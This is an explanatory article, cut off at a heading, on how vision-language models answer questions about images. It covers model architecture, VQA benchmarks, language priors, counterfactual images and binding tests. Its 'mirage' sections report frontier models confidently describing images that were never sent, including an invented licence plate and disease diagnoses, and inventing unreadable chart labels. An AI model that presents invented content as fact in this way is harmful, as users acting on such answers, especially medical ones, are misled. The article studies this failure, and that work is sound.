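# How reliably vision-language models answer compositional and unfamiliar questions about images

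## How a model answers a question about a picture

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input, and most current VLMs reply in text. People use them to describe photographs, read forms and charts, and answer questions about what a picture shows, a task called visual question answering (VQA). Current models score highly on many VQA tests, but they still fail on some questions that combine several visual facts, and on pictures or questions unlike those in their training.

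### The task

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out the general task of answering a free-form question about an image accurately, with both question and answer in ordinary language. Earlier work had used small datasets and narrow questions, in one case limiting answers to 16 colours and 894 kinds of object. Agrawal and colleagues asked online workers to write questions that would stump an imaginary "smart robot" but that any person could answer by looking at the picture. They gathered about 760,000 questions on 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes, and ten people answered each question.

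The scoring rule gives an answer min(*n*/3, 1) marks, where *n* is the number of people who wrote exactly that answer, so three or more matches earn full marks. The rule ignores synonyms, so "sofa" can score lower than "couch", which partly explains why people themselves scored only 83.3%.

The best model in that first study scored 58.2%. It picked its answer from a list of the 1,000 most frequent answers, which covered 82.67% of the answers people had given. The model therefore could not have been right for roughly one answer in six.

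In open-domain VQA, the image may be a holiday photograph, a scanned invoice or a child's drawing, the question may be about anything in it, and there is no list of permitted answers. This is how people use VLMs today. No test can cover every possible image and question, so every score comes from a sample that somebody chose.

### From pixels to words

In an example photograph of a kitchen, 960 pixels wide and 640 high, a chair stands to the right of a white refrigerator. The question is "What is the piece of furniture to the right of the white refrigerator?" Its wording follows the style of *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019), a test built by generating millions of questions from photographs in which people had labelled the objects, their properties and their positions.

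Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The details below come from open models, whose makers publish their designs. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes that Google, by contrast, does not disclose the architecture of its Gemini models.

The software first cuts the kitchen photograph into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which form a grid of 60 by 40, or 2,400 patches. The model flattens the pixel values of each patch into a list and multiplies that list by learned weights to produce a vector, or row of numbers (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). The vision encoder then refines the vectors by self-attention, in which each vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the others. A patch of plain white door gives little information by itself, but after several rounds of mixing, its vector can also carry the information that the patch belongs to a tall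 appliance.

Processing thousands of vectors takes a lot of computation, so the model merges neighbouring ones. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba's Qwen team, the connector compresses each block of 2 by 2 vectors into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The kitchen's 2,400 patches become 600 visual tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

Google's open Gemma 4 models instead limit each picture to a maximum of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), they resize the picture to fit within that maximum, then pool the encoder's output in blocks of 3 by 3. Under this rule, the kitchen photograph yields 60 tokens at the smallest setting and 1,080 at the largest. At the smallest, each token covers about 96 by 107 pixels of the original, so a chair leg and the edge of the refrigerator can easily fall into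 the same token.

How much accuracy a model loses with fewer image tokens depends on the question. On InfographicVQA, a test of reading infographics, the largest Gemma 4 model (31 billion parameters, July 2026) scored 92.0 with 1,120 tokens and 82.8 with 280. The 12-billion-parameter version fell from 88.4 to 58.7. On MMMU Pro, a test of academic questions with figures, the largest model fell only from 76.9 to 75.8 with the same reduction. Some wrong answers therefore arise before the language model starts reasoning, because it never receives the necessary detail.

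The connector also converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. It is often a network of two layers, and it can be tiny compared with the parts it joins. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a connector of 50 million parameters between the vision encoder of Kimi K2.6 and two large text-only models, GLM 5.2 and 5.3, whose weights they left unchanged. They wanted to learn which visual abilities a language model can gain this way and which remain limited. The Qwen team first trained the connector alone, on about 67 billion tokens, and then adjusted all three parts together.

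After the connector, the image has no special status. The visual tokens sit in the language model's context, the sequence it works from, beside the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this step for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL: the model receives the image vectors just as it would the vector of any other token. The language model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. For an answer made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, the calculation is

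p(a₁, …, aₙ | image, question) = ∏ p(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, image, question)

which means that each token's probability depends on the picture, the question and the tokens already written. For the kitchen, "chair" might get 0.7 and "table" 0.2. The software takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the model produces an end marker. Random drawing is one reason why the same question can get two different answers.

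This procedure does not guarantee that the model finds a refrigerator, checks that it is white, moves to the right and names what is there. Hudson and Manning attached a short program listing such steps to each of their questions, but a VLM does not have to follow one. Any such steps that the model does carry out use the same weights that store what it has learned from text about what kitchens usually contain.

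The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 departs from the three-part design because it has no separate vision encoder. A single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters replaces an encoder with 550 million, and raw patches go almost straight into the language model. According to *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), the model's early and middle layers take on the encoder's role, and its output depends strongly on the vectors at the image positions up to layer 22, near the midpoint of the network.

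### Models that only score a match

An older kind of model, the dual encoder, turns an image into one vector and a text into another, and measures how similar they are. It therefore cannot directly answer the kitchen question. The best-known example is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet.

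The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes training on batches of *N* matched image-text pairs. The model computes the cosine similarity between each image's vector and each text's vector, which gives an *N* × *N* table. Training raises the *N* entries for the matched pairs and lowers the rest. The cosine similarity of vectors u and v is u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

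To answer a question, a dual encoder needs someone to write candidate answers. It scores "a chair to the right of a white refrigerator" and "a table to the right of a white refrigerator" against the picture, for example, and picks the one with the higher score. It cannot answer "chair" if no candidate includes the word. The dual encoder also compresses the whole picture into one vector before comparing it with any text, whereas the language model in a VLM can draw on hundreds of separate visual tokens while it processes the question.

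Many papers use "VLM" for both dual encoders and models that generate text, which causes confusion when results for one are applied to the other. *CompoSET* (2026), a test of how well models match images to captions, covers 22 dual encoders and reports text-generating models separately, on the grounds that the two kinds of score are not directly comparable. A poor result for CLIP, a dual encoder, is therefore weak evidence about a text-generating model.

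Evidence about dual encoders is still relevant to VLMs, because builders of VLMs often reuse the image half of a dual encoder. The vision encoders of Qwen3-VL and *AMALIA-VL* (2026), a model for European Portuguese, both started out as part of SigLIP-2, a successor to CLIP. Whether a VLM inherits a dual encoder's weaknesses depends on which part of the dual encoder causes them. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the way image and text are compared. The encoder often picks up the individual facts correctly, but the single similarity score doesn't reflect how they fit together. If that is right, a language model that uses the same encoder's output could do better.

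### Training terms and the software around the model

Four further terms come up constantly in this field.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. After general training on roughly two trillion tokens, the Qwen team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on about 1.2 million examples.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working out an answer, such as "The refrigerator is on the left. Beside it stands a chair." Gemma 4 has a thinking mode that produces such text before the reply, and the Qwen team trained separate "thinking" versions of its models on worked examples that contain chains of thought.

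In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each result, for example by comparing it with a known answer or running tests on code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. If the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess of "chair" gets the same reward as the same answer reached by examining the image carefully.

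A harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools, take several steps and keep notes. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. With a suitable harness, a model could enlarge the area beside the refrigerator before it answers. A score obtained with a harness measures the model and the harness together, and the same model may score lower without it.

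### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the average score on one test. A reliable model is also right for the right reason, stays right on unfamiliar images and questions, answers correctly on every attempt, and has confidence that matches how often it is right. The measure pass^k is based on success in all *k* attempts, while pass@k requires only one. If a model's confidence is well matched, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

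Two models with the same overall accuracy can differ widely on one kind of question. Suppose each model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and 250 of the questions ask what is to the left or right of something. The first model's mistakes are spread evenly, so it is 80% accurate on every kind of question. The second answers all 750 of the other questions correctly but only 50 of the 250 about left and right, or 20%. A blind user who asked the second model what is to the left or right of something in a room would get a wrong answer four times in five, compared with one time in five from the first.

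Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on each kind of question, weighted by how many of each kind the test makers included. If half of the questions had been about left and right, the same second model would have scored 60%. Its failures are predictable, though, while the first model's errors could turn up anywhere. A user who knew about the second model's weakness could stop asking it about left and right, and it would make no mistakes on the rest of this test. But the user can't learn about that weakness from the 80% figure.

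Hudson and Manning called accuracy "potentially misleading" in 2019 and proposed several measures to accompany it. One of them, consistency, takes the questions a model has answered correctly and tests it on others whose answers follow from those. For example, a model that correctly says a red apple is to the left of a white plate should also say that the plate is to the right of the apple. The best model they tested had an accuracy of 54.1% and a consistency of 81.6%, compared with 89.3% and 98.4% for people, so it failed nearly one in five of these follow-up questions. That model is long obsolete, but consistency can still reveal weaknesses that accuracy alone does not. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of how researchers test such models, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) find that this problem recurs throughout the field's history. Scores climb after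 a new test appears, but the high scores often hide basic weaknesses.

A model can get the kitchen question wrong in several ways. It may say "table" because kitchens usually have tables, making little use of the picture. It may attach "white" to the wrong object and name whatever stands beside a white stove. It may do each step correctly on its own, finding the refrigerator when asked for it and naming the chair when pointed to it, and still fail when one question requires both. If the piece of furniture is a piano, the model may have seen many pianos and refrigerators in training but never the two side by side. The picture may be a thermal image or a rough pencil sketch, unlike the photographs that the model mostly learned from. The chair may be so small that it is lost when patches are merged, or the model may represent the chair clearly but confuse left with right. The model may also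 answer "chair" on the first attempt and "stool" on the second, with equal confidence.

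## Answering from expectation instead of the picture

A model that answers "table" to the kitchen question because kitchens usually have tables is relying on a language prior, a tendency to give certain answers that it learned from text or from the statistics of earlier answers. Its answers should follow p(answer | image, question), but a strong prior keeps them close to p(answer | question), which doesn't depend on the image.

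Prior knowledge is often useful. For example, knowing what kitchens contain helps a model or a person recognise a chair half hidden by a counter. But a lucky guess based on the question alone gets the same score as a correct answer based on the picture. To distinguish between them, researchers run a blind test, in which a model answers a visual benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with the images removed. Questions that the model still answers correctly are poor evidence that it can interpret images.

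### Early attempts to close the shortcut

If the answer to 60 of 100 sports questions is "tennis", a model that always says "tennis" scores 60% without using the images. Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, rebuilt the VQA dataset to prevent this. Each question in the new version, VQA v2, comes with two similar images that have different answers, such as a woman swinging a tennis racket and a woman swinging a baseball bat. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer to both, so it can get at most one right. VQA-CP, a later rearrangement of the data, has different common answers in training and testing.

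Pairing works well for everyday photographs, but it is harder to find a suitable second image for an exam question about a circuit diagram, and the wording of such questions contains more clues. Two later tests, MMStar and MMMU-Pro, therefore used language models to filter candidate questions, trying to drop those the models could answer without the images.

How well a filter of this kind works depends on the models used to build it. A newer model may be able to answer the remaining questions without the image, because it may know more facts or have been trained on the questions themselves, since the tests are public. *DatBench* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) found that up to 70% of the questions in some evaluations can still be answered without the image.

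### Describing images that nobody sent

People sometimes ask about a photograph that they forgot to attach or that failed to upload. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how frontier models (the most capable at the time) respond when this happens. They call it a "mirage" when a model confidently describes an image that nobody supplied, without expressing doubt or mentioning that it is assuming anything.

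Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays to birds and newspapers. One question is what licence plate number the picture shows. The team sent each question as text alone, with no hint that an image was missing. They then used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that did neither.

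Frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% when averaged over the categories. The team then added an instruction common in benchmark testing, to base all statements on the visual evidence. Although there was no visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

The replies were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd that was not there. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with correct textbook details for the tissue it named.

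Invented answers to medical questions tended towards disease. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from a missing image, 200 times for each of five kinds of image, such as an ECG or a photograph of a mole. Together, diagnoses of disease far outnumbered "normal" results and refusals, and heart attack and melanoma were among the most common. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so the result applies more to failed uploads than to users who forgot the picture. Companies' own chat apps reported the missing image more often than the same models did through an API, but mentioning an attachment largely removed that advantage.

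Models can also answer from expectation when only part of the picture is unreadable. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single labels in charts from scientific papers, using only labels that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart. One blurred label read "Academic Funding", but GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the figure. GPT-5.2 invented content for 96% of the unreadable labels, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of such cases. On ordinary reasoning questions about the charts, the two models scored similarly, at 78.4% and 81.0%.

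### How much of a score survives without images

A mirage doesn't have to be wrong. If the wording of a question gives the answer away, a model can describe an imaginary picture and still pick the right option. To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score for each pair of model and benchmark:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

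On MMMU-Pro, for example, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without images (47.9%) and scored 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or about 63%. MMMU-Pro is one of the tests whose makers had already tried to remove questions that text-only models could answer.

The team calculated the score for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six widely used benchmarks, three general and three medical. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. For every model on every benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them.

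These figures look worse than they are because the formula doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the medical tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions in the version used here, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model with 70% accuracy on it would have a mirage score of 71% even if it guessed at random when the image was missing. On a yes/no test, blind accuracy is also almost certain to exceed the gain from images, because guessing alone gets about 50% and leaves at most about 50 points to gain.

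The MMMU-Pro questions in this experiment had four options each, so random guessing would score 25%. Without the images, GPT-5.1 scored 23 points above that, and the images added another 28. For Gemini 3 Pro, the corresponding figures were 20 and 36. Both models therefore gained more from the images than they had gained over chance from the text alone. The test still has a serious flaw, because its questions are supposed to require an image, yet both models scored at least 20 points above chance without one.

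Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, without including the X-rays. On private test questions, the model beat every frontier VLM in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

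Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers during its original training. During fine-tuning, it must have learned regularities in how the questions and options were written, such as which kinds of option tend to be correct. The result shows that a model could top this ranking and still be useless to a patient. It doesn't show whether the model or the radiologists read X-rays better, because the radiologists had no comparable practice on 100,000 questions. It also doesn't show that the frontier models relied on the same regularities, because they hadn't been through this fine-tuning.

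Test makers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, both with and without such a notice, and its accuracy was lower with the notice on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the notice in 23 subject categories, worse in five and equally well in two.

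They suggest that a model which behaves as if it had an image can draw on hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when openly guessing. That is possible, but the notice may instead make the model more cautious or less thorough, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, a filter that asks a model to guess will let through some questions that the same model can answer without the image. Memorisation probably contributes too. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two medical benchmarks rose when the prompt merely named the benchmark, which would be strange if the model had never encountered its questions.

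### From a high score to visual understanding

Developers often present a high benchmark score as evidence that a model understands images. The argument needs two premises:

1. The questions can't be answered without the image.
2. The model gets its answers from the image.

Models' scores without the images show that a large part of several well-known tests can be answered without looking at the picture. The problem is so severe in ReXVQA that its score is close to worthless as a measure of vision.

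The premise about the model is harder to judge. Blind tests only measure what a model does without an image, and a model that can answer a question that way may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they are not claiming that models never use images.

Some of the best evidence on this point comes from their own cleaning procedure, B-Clean. It works as follows:

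1. Each of the models to be compared answers the whole benchmark without images.
2. The researchers remove every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. As an optional extra, they train a text-only model on the removed questions and also drop whatever that model can answer.
4. All the models answer the remaining questions, this time with the images.

Asadi and colleagues applied the procedure, without the optional step, to Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Many of these removals must have been due to luck, so they don't show that three quarters of the questions were faulty. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, so even a perfect four-option test would lose more than half its questions to lucky guesses.

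| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, full → cleaned | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The MMMU-Pro results support the objection. None of the three models had answered any of those 428 questions correctly without the image, but they got around 70% right with it. It's hard to see how they could have done that without using the images.

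Results on MicroVQA were very different. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on its five-option questions, where random guessing would score about 20%. A score below chance makes sense if the model often gives the same answer with the image as without it, because the cleaning removed every question it had answered correctly without the image. A model that always repeated its image-free answers would score zero. The remaining questions may also be harder, or more often mislabelled, than the ones removed. Still, these results suggest that a model can depend heavily on images in one field and hardly at all in another. Two of the three benchmarks also ranked the models differently after cleaning, which matters to anyone choosing a model by its ranking.

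### Looking for mirages inside the model

When an image is present, nobody can tell from the reply alone whether the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a question. The paper mainly studies two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

They first needed examples of answers that did and didn't depend on the image, which they labelled indirectly by running each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model objected without the image that it couldn't see anything. They also had another model rephrase each question four times, and looked for cases where one wording produced a mirage-like reply and another didn't.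 This gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same question but opposite labels.

They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the label from the activations. The basic version computes

p(mirage-like) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If such a simple formula works, the information is present in the activations in an easily readable form.

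On the paired examples from VQA-RAD, this probe was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that saw only the wording of the replies reached 62% and 59%, so the activations seem to contain information that the wording doesn't. The probe's advantage was often smaller on the other benchmarks. For Qwen on MMMU-Pro, the probe reached 57.8% and the text classifier 54.8%.

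Another version of the probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, was right up to 98% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the image. A probe with access to the activations from that run may just detect that the model was refusing to answer.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come from two mechanisms. In some cases the model answers from the text alone and ignores the picture. In others the question contains too few clues to the answer, and the model builds an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. The researchers measured how much a question's wording raises the probability of the correct answer compared with an empty question such as "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the wording raised this probability on MMMU-Pro and the medical exam questions but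 lowered it on VQA-RAD. Mirage-like replies were still common on VQA-RAD, which fits the second mechanism.

If they are right, rewriting questions to remove clues would prevent only some mirages. But they infer the two mechanisms indirectly, mostly from differences between benchmarks, and they call the account a hypothesis that still needs testing by intervening in the model's activations.

### Pictures that contradict memory

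A more direct way to test whether a model uses the picture is to show it a counterfactual image, one altered to contradict what is usually true. If a model is shown a dog with five legs and answers that it has four, the answer almost certainly came from memory.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, built a large test on this idea by making small changes to familiar subjects. They added a leg to 91 kinds of animal, a stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and a row or column to chess and Sudoku boards. They also changed flags, chess positions and optical illusions. A seventh group of images used grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern, so the misleading expectation came from the image itself. People checked the generated pictures and rejected unclear ones.

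The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests had often put a false statement into the question, so it was hard to tell whether the text or the picture had misled the model.

All five models tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) scored 100% on the unaltered pictures, which shows that they knew the subjects. On the altered pictures they averaged 17.05%, with 2.12% for animals, 2.26% for game boards and 6.13% for logos. The optical illusions raise the overall average, because their questions were yes/no and the models scored about 51% on them, no better than chance. Without the illusions, the average would be 11.4%.

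The great majority of the wrong answers matched the usual fact. Vo and colleagues report a "bias rate" of 75.70%, the percentage of all answers, right or wrong, that matched it, and only about 17% of the answers were right. On the grids, where the models had no outside knowledge to rely on, 56% of the wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. A model that was merely bad at counting would have spread its errors over more numbers.

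The models also failed on questions that didn't require counting, such as whether a five-legged animal was "an animal with 4 legs". They answered these correctly for only 25% of the altered pictures. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, counting accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the bias rate fell from 76% to 35%. The background apparently helps a model recognise the subject, and recognition triggers the remembered answer. Instructing the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference.

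People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96% on this test, so some of the pictures are not easy. Even the lowest of these scores is well above the best model's 20.25%.

Models have improved a lot on this benchmark since then. ByteDance's research group, Seed, published results for its own and competitors' models, first in the *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and then on the *Seed2.0* web page.

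| Model | Score on the altered-image benchmark | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (best of the original five) | 20.25% | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 High | 21.7% | ByteDance Seed, Seed1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2% | ByteDance Seed, Seed1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 High | 42.8% | ByteDance Seed, Seed2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% | ByteDance Seed, Seed1.8 |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0% | ByteDance Seed, Seed1.8 |
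| Gemini 3.1 Pro High | 73.5% | ByteDance Seed, Seed2.0 |
| Seed2.0 Lite (April 2026) | 80.6% | ByteDance Seed, Seed2.0 |

Scoring may differ between sources, since Gemini 2.5 Pro has 24.3% in the Seed1.8 comparison but 16.02% in the original study. That difference is far too small to explain a rise from 20% to 80%, so the 2025 numbers no longer describe the best models.

It is less clear what has improved. The images have been public since 2025, and developers now report scores on them, so some may have trained their models on similar pictures. A model could learn that a slightly odd Adidas logo probably has four stripes without getting better at answering from the picture in general.

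New images give some idea of how far the improvement extends. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures covering 379 subjects. The altered pictures included rabbits with four ears and cars with six wheels. Most of the counts were small, so that difficulty with counting would matter less. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. About 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave the usual count. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched the usual count only about a third of the time.

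People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people who saw the image for a few seconds, so one person alone would probably score somewhat lower.

Claude Sonnet 5, one of two closed models in the test, scored highest on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on altered ones. Two much smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered pictures.

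These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' thinking modes for the main test, while several of the table's entries come from models set to reason at length. When they switched thinking on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of only 3.8 points. No frontier model has published results on both sets of images under the same conditions, so the best models of late 2026 might do well on the new pictures too.

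The models gave the usual count more often when a part was missing, such as a leg from a four-legged animal (64–67% of cases), than when there was an extra part (22–36%). This matters in practice because missing parts are much more common than extra ones. Plenty of people own a three-legged dog, for example, and a factory inspector needs to know which screw is absent.

The effect of altering an image also depends on the subject area. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares answers to original and altered images in five areas. In counting, GPT-5's score fell from 93.2% on the originals to 15.1% on the altered images, and nearly all its errors matched the prior. On industrial images, its score rose from 72.6% to 85.1%. On medical images, it fell from 60.8% to 31.5%, but the score on the originals was already low, so priors can't be the whole explanation.

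Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the remembered answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the word itself wasn't the trigger. A warning that some images had been altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised it by the same amount, which suggests that recognising the subject from the picture is at least partly responsible. "Language prior" can therefore be a misleading name, because the expectation may have come from text but still need a picture to trigger it.

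The models seem to receive at least some of the information they need. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, and it told the leg counts apart with 95% accuracy. In CounterCount, Qwen3-VL 8B gave the relevant parts of the image 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. When the researchers increased attention to those parts, accuracy rose across 14 open models, but only by 3.3 points on average, even though they had marked the right regions by hand and chosen the best of 12 settings for each model. A lack of attention to the right regions therefore leaves most of the gap between ordinary and altered pictures unexplained.

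## Attaching attributes and relations to the right objects

Binding means attaching each attribute or relation to the right object, and a model that does use the picture can still fail at it. For example, given a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, a model may detect both colours and both objects but answer "red" when asked what colour the ball is.

The picture contains two pairs, (red, cube) and (blue, ball). A model without binding keeps only the list "red, blue, cube, ball", which fits a blue cube and a red ball equally well. Researchers call this kind of model a "bag of words", because it treats a caption as a collection of words in no particular order. If two captions C and C′ contain the same words, a bag-of-words model gives them the same score s for any image I:

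s(I, C) = s(I, C′)

A model that recognizes objects but not the relations between them can pass most tests. It can pick the right caption for a photograph of a horse eating grass from thousands of captions about kitchens, trains and dogs just by recognizing "horse" and "grass". It has difficulty when the alternative is "the grass is eating the horse".

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, measured how much word order matters in ordinary tests. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard collections and had several models match the captions with photographs. Most models' scores fell only slightly. Cutting up the photographs and rearranging the pieces also made little difference to most models. The researchers suggest that training encourages models to ignore word order, because a dual encoder's training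 batches seldom contain two captions with the same words in different roles.

### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test that a model can't pass if it ignores word order. Four experts put together 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one example, the captions are "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The model scores how well each caption fits each photograph. The scores below are invented.

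| | Photo of a mug in grass | Photo of grass in a mug |
|---|---|---|
| "a mug in some grass" | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| "some grass in a mug" | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The text score is 1 if the model gives the right caption a higher number than the wrong one for both photographs. Here it is 1, because 0.30 is more than 0.26 and 0.35 is more than 0.33. The image score is 1 if the model gives the right photograph the higher number for both captions. Here it is 0, because "a mug in some grass" gets a higher number with the wrong photograph (0.33) than with the right one (0.30). The group score is 1 only if the text and image scores are both 1, so it is also 0.

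A model that produced random numbers would get a text score of 1 in a quarter of the examples, and likewise an image score of 1 in a quarter. For a group score of 1, the two correct pairings must have the two highest of the four numbers. Six different pairs could rank highest, and only one is right, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.67%.

None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested reached that level. CLIP scored 30.75% for text, 10.50% for images and 8.00% for the group, and the best group score of any model was 14.50%. People scored 89.50%, 88.50% and 85.50%. A model that ranks the same photograph higher for both captions scores zero, while random guessing is sometimes right, so a score below chance doesn't mean that a model has less information than a random guesser.

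These scores are out of date. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) measured a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They rated how well each caption matched a photograph by the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the photograph shows what the caption describes. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, so 69.75% probably understates what the best ones can do in late 2026.

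### Training on swapped captions

With only 400 examples, Winoground is too small to show which attributes and relations models find hardest. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), which has more than 50,000 test cases. In its attribute and relation tests, the model sees one photograph and chooses between a correct caption and one that swaps the objects' attributes or roles. CLIP scored 62% on attributes and 63% on relations, compared with 50% for guessing.

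They then tried to teach CLIP the difference. To train their version, NegCLIP, they paired each caption with a "hard negative", a wrong caption made by swapping some of its words. During training, the model compares each batch of N images with 2N captions instead of N and learns to give the swapped ones lower scores. They also added photographs very similar to those already in the batch. NegCLIP scored 71% on attributes and 81% on relations. When it had to pick out the original caption from among four scrambled versions, accuracy on one collection rose from 46% to 86%.

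People can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing a picture, so a model could achieve much of NegCLIP's gain by learning to avoid strange sentences. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this problem with two text-only models, one rating a sentence's plausibility and the other its grammar. On nine of ten existing test tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

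SugarCrepe is their replacement, made in three stages:

1. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, such as "a man standing in front of a laptop computer" for a man who was sitting.
2. People removed any that happened to be true of the photograph.
3. A program compared the plausibility and grammar ratings of each right and wrong caption. It then discarded examples until the right caption had the advantage about as often as the wrong one.

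Hsieh and colleagues concluded that earlier tests had hugely overestimated the benefit of training on hard negatives. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) report that CLIP scores 73.0% on SugarCrepe and NegCLIP scores 83.6%. CLIP reaches 81.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, the photo collection that both NegCLIP and SugarCrepe draw on. Most of NegCLIP's improvement may therefore come from training on similar photographs and captions.

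Hard negatives seem to help more on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, where CLIP scores 63.3%, the ordinary fine-tuned version 68.9% and NegCLIP 76.6%. But this gain doesn't transfer well to a new test with computer-generated scenes of simple objects, described below, where NegCLIP's group score is 1.8% and CLIP's is 1.4%.

Dual encoders are getting better at SugarCrepe. A fine-tuned version of Perception Encoder, a newer dual encoder, scores 90.1% overall but only 80.3% on the swaps.

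### Are these models bags of words?

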